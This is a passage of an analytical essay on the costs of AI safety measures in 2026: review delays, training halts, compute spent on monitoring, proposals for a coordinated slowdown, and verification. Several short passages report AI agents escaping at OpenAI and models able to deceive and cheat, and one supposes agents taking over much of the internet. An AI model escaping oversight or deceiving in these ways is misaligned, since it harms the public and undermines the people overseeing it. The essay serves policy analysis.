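| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company mostly chose automation. Human reviewers kept approving about half of all pull requests without comment, but reviews with written comments became much rarer. Near the end of the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes without a person. When people did review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable changes by the same author.

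He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is a little generous, since the share of pull requests that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. The share that undid earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. This is mildly reassuring about quality, but laxer reviewers also reject less, and developers revert only the faults they notice. The study covers one company that paid for unlimited AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. He and colleagues therefore treat the gain as an upper bound.

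Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at how much of the extra work reaches users. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similarly active ones from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately. With every generation of AI tools in use, the increase shrinks at nearly every step towards a finished product:

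| What developers produce | With AI, compared with similar developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times (180% more) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (30% more) |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one hardly makes up for a shortage of the other. If the two count equally at some stage (an assumption made here for illustration), the output of that stage is

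Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the AI output that arrives from the stage before and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Doubling X raises the output by 21% and multiplying it by ten raises it by 26%. After that, more AI output makes almost no difference, and the only way to speed up is to add human effort or need less of it.

Review may not be the only bottleneck. Developers might also release less because the extra code is worse, or because nobody wants the product. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them. Their data mostly leave out software that companies write for internal use, which includes most of an AI laboratory's research code.

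Neither study measures safety review. A code reviewer checks whether a change works, while a safety reviewer would have to check whether a model has picked up aims that nobody intended, and counting reverts would not reveal the safety reviewer's mistakes. The studies do give reason to worry about incentives. The company in the first study had a target for the speed of review but apparently none for its depth, and reviews became shallower.

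### Halts, idle chips and missing people

Review takes time in every cycle, while the other burdens arise occasionally or use chips and staff. The figures from 2026 are limited, and most come from the companies that bore these burdens.

| Cost | Best available figure | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|
| Review in every cycle | 20% longer human review for AI-written code, at an ordinary software company | researchers who wait for the result |
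| Halts | two weeks and 11 days at OpenAI | the company and its investors |
| False trips | no figure from a laboratory | the teams whose work stops |
| Compute | monitoring takes about a fifth as much as the work it covers, at OpenAI | other jobs that need the chips |
| Staff | about 150 engineers, then over 100 more people, at Anthropic | the teams they leave |
| Ground lost to rivals | part of a lead of several months, by Anthropic's own estimate | the company that waits |

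OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or about 7% of a year, but each stopped only some of the work. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were said to be working on new, more powerful models while they paused some training to investigate incidents. OpenAI therefore probably lost less than 7% of a year's development time, unless restarting took a long time.

The research time lost to false trips is the number of trips multiplied by their length and by the share of research that stops. Ten needless half-day halts a year would lose five days if each stopped all research, but little more than an hour if each stopped a hundredth of it.

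If a laboratory can't buy more chips, monitoring that uses a fifth as much compute as the monitored work leaves that work with about 17% fewer chips. A halt instead frees chips that can be used to test models or serve customers, so the laboratory loses development time but not necessarily money.

By a LinkedIn count, Anthropic had about 5,567 employees in July, so the staff it has moved to security and related work make up at most about 5% of the company. That share probably understates the effect on research, because some of them were senior technical leaders. Adding up every row would count some time twice, because someone who moves to security during a halt might otherwise have been waiting for it to end.

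*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the only estimates of how long Anthropic's measures would delay particular levels of AI. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 75% risk figure in Gan's model. His estimates also come from a model rather than observation, and they are medians of very wide ranges.

| Waiting period before a new model may do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
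|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland himself calls these assumptions generous. Even so, the four-week delay estimated for the 14-day rule is only a third of the 84 days that Häggström got by adding up six waits.

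By contrast, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its pretraining run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, the length of a halt is a poor guide to how long it delays dangerous capabilities. His group wants a full pause, so it has a reason to find smaller measures inadequate, but the low figure is plausible for such a narrow halt.

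### Ground lost to rivals

A delay of a few weeks could still hurt a company in a close race. According to Epoch AI, the median stay at the top of its capabilities index is about seven weeks, and models that anyone can download lag the best ones by about four months. OpenAI's halts of 11 and 14 days were about a fifth and a quarter of that median stay, and each was roughly a tenth of the lag.

That comparison suggests that the halts set OpenAI back against its competitors, but it doesn't measure by how much. A company's place in the index depends on when it releases models, and it can finish a model months before releasing it. The halts stopped only part of the research, and OpenAI's main rival also paused some of its training that summer, so the gap between them may hardly have changed. There is also a lot of variation around the median, and a company that loses first place may retake it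 with its next model. Measuring the setback would require knowing when OpenAI's next models would have been ready without the halts, and only OpenAI could know that, if anyone does.

The most direct estimate comes from Amodei, who wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Amodei benefits from looking self-sacrificing. But Anthropic also told investors in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

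Going public has probably made it harder for Anthropic to wait. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but the company adopted one of 14. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* treats the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competition. Amodei replies that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting immediately on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

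Delays also harm customers and the public. In 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). People who relied on those models had to do without them. The harm to the public could be much larger if AI speeds up medicine as much as its makers hope. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Neither the people harmed by delays nor those who would suffer in a disaster have a part in the decision.

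### The case for slowing together

If every company slowed by the same amount, none would fall behind, but the public would still wait longer for the benefits. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in late July, with 1,224 signatures from employees of the leading AI companies.

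The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It argues that capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably explains why so many people could sign it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and why both their companies endorsed it. OpenAI also helped with the wording.

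thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a count of the signatures from around the day of publication. The staff numbers come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares can't replace a survey of researchers. The signatories were self-selected, the staff numbers include people who do no research, and employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter. Many of the most senior people signed, so the letter is better evidence of what the companies' technical leaders think than of what a typical researcher thinks.

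The signatories also want different things. Geoff Penington of OpenAI used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but now rather wishes they were harder to find. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether slowing will ever be necessary but considers it negligent not to have a plan. Outside the companies, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticizes the letter for playing down the danger and says better security won't contain a self-improving superintelligence.

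Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would rather continue whatever the others do, so it would need a penalty to slow down, even if it trusted a rival's promise to do the same. But some laboratories may prefer to slow down if the others really do, and reliable information about the others could be enough to persuade them. The endorsements fit this second description, though endorsing a request for tools requires little of a company. Nobody has tested which description is right, and the answer could differ between companies.

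In his September essay, Amodei went further than the letter and asked for a slowdown. He thinks calls to pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models can act, deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability and they used the time well.

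By Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's own measures would gain far less time than Amodei asked for. The 14-day wait gains two to four weeks. Even the 60-to-90-day wait that he wants Congress to impose would gain at most about five months, less than half of the shorter period he asked for, a year. Gaining a full year would require much longer waits, less research, or both.

Lifland thinks even a year or two is far too little. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so he wants to pause AI research soon and negotiate an international deal during the pause. If the negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree largely about how long the safety research will take, and neither has strong evidence for their estimate.

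### Objections to a shared slowdown

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal. Mark Zuckerberg did not, and pointed to Meta's own delay instead. His position is reasonable if every company can be relied on to hold back its own dangerous models, but it does not account for the competition described in the letter, which Meta's chief scientist signed.

President Trump turned the idea down because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The proposal was also criticized in China, where it was described as a "Cold War playbook" and the newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's plan does give China grounds for suspicion, because China would be agreeing to stay behind. He insists that China must not overtake America during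 a slowdown and wants tighter limits on the chips it can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

If a slowdown disappointed investors, many people who have never used an AI model could also lose savings. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on optimism about AI and that those shares make up a third of American wealth. But so much exposure makes a serious accident more expensive too, so it is not clearly an argument against slowing down.

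Relations between the two governments have improved a little since. In late September they set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But the hotline is for reporting accidents after they happen, and neither government has agreed to slow AI development. At home, Amodei's November outline would let the government block the training of a model as well as its release. Lifland expects bitter disputes over individual decisions but supports that power because he trusts the companies' judgement less than the government's.

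Companies can't easily arrange a slowdown among themselves either, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products can violate competition law. That is why Amodei says some forms of coordination will need government support. This may be the strongest reason for the letter's request, since the American government could remove this legal obstacle without ordering anyone to slow down.

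### Checking that everyone has slowed

Even a willing company would want proof that its rivals had slowed too. The measures differ a lot in how much an outsider would have to see to check compliance. An inspector checking a cap on research compute needs to know how many chips a company has and what jobs they run. A postponed training run is harder to verify because only the company has the original schedule. The 14-day rule is probably the hardest, since someone has to distinguish capability research from exempt safety work.

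This may be one reason to prefer compute caps, as Lifland does, to Amodei's idea of blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer. Compute caps can be checked by counting chips, but Amodei's idea requires someone to judge whether safety has improved enough.

Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not yet given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because protecting trade secrets makes it expensive and awkward. A rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on evaluators who see only what the company is comfortable showing them.

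An agreement can be useful even if verification is imperfect. If a company gains little by cheating for a few weeks, inspectors only have to catch large or lasting violations. A hidden training run on most of a company's chips should be much easier to catch than a few researchers quietly using a forbidden model. As the loop gets stronger, a cheating company could pull ahead faster, so verification would have to be more accurate.

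### What incidents cost

Controls slow development, but so do incidents. Amodei considers the economic damage from the Hugging Face attack minimal, but the halts that followed may have delayed OpenAI's development far more than the victims' losses would suggest.

An early halt can therefore save time later. If OpenAI had investigated for another week before restarting its cybersecurity tests on 8 July, it would have delayed some tests but might have prevented the break-in and the much longer halts that followed. This is easy to say in hindsight, and the agents might have found another way out. Agents also escaped again in September, after OpenAI's long summer halt, so more time doesn't guarantee a better result.

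A three-day precautionary halt saves development time on average if it has a better than 3 in 14, or 21%, chance of preventing a two-week halt. Nearly four out of five early halts could therefore be false trips without slowing the laboratory overall. That share could be even higher if the early halt stops only a few tests and the later one would stop a large part of the research.

This comparison counts only the laboratory's own time. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as those at OpenAI, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A halt that removed a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage would prevent $1 billion in damage on average. Most of that benefit would go to people outside the company, so a company that weighs only its own losses will halt too rarely.

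Liability law can move some of the cost back to AI companies. Amodei opposes weakening it, and wants companies to be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every AI regulation. That responsibility would give a chief executive a financial reason to listen to the risk department. Liability works much less well for the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and a court can award damages only after the harm is done.
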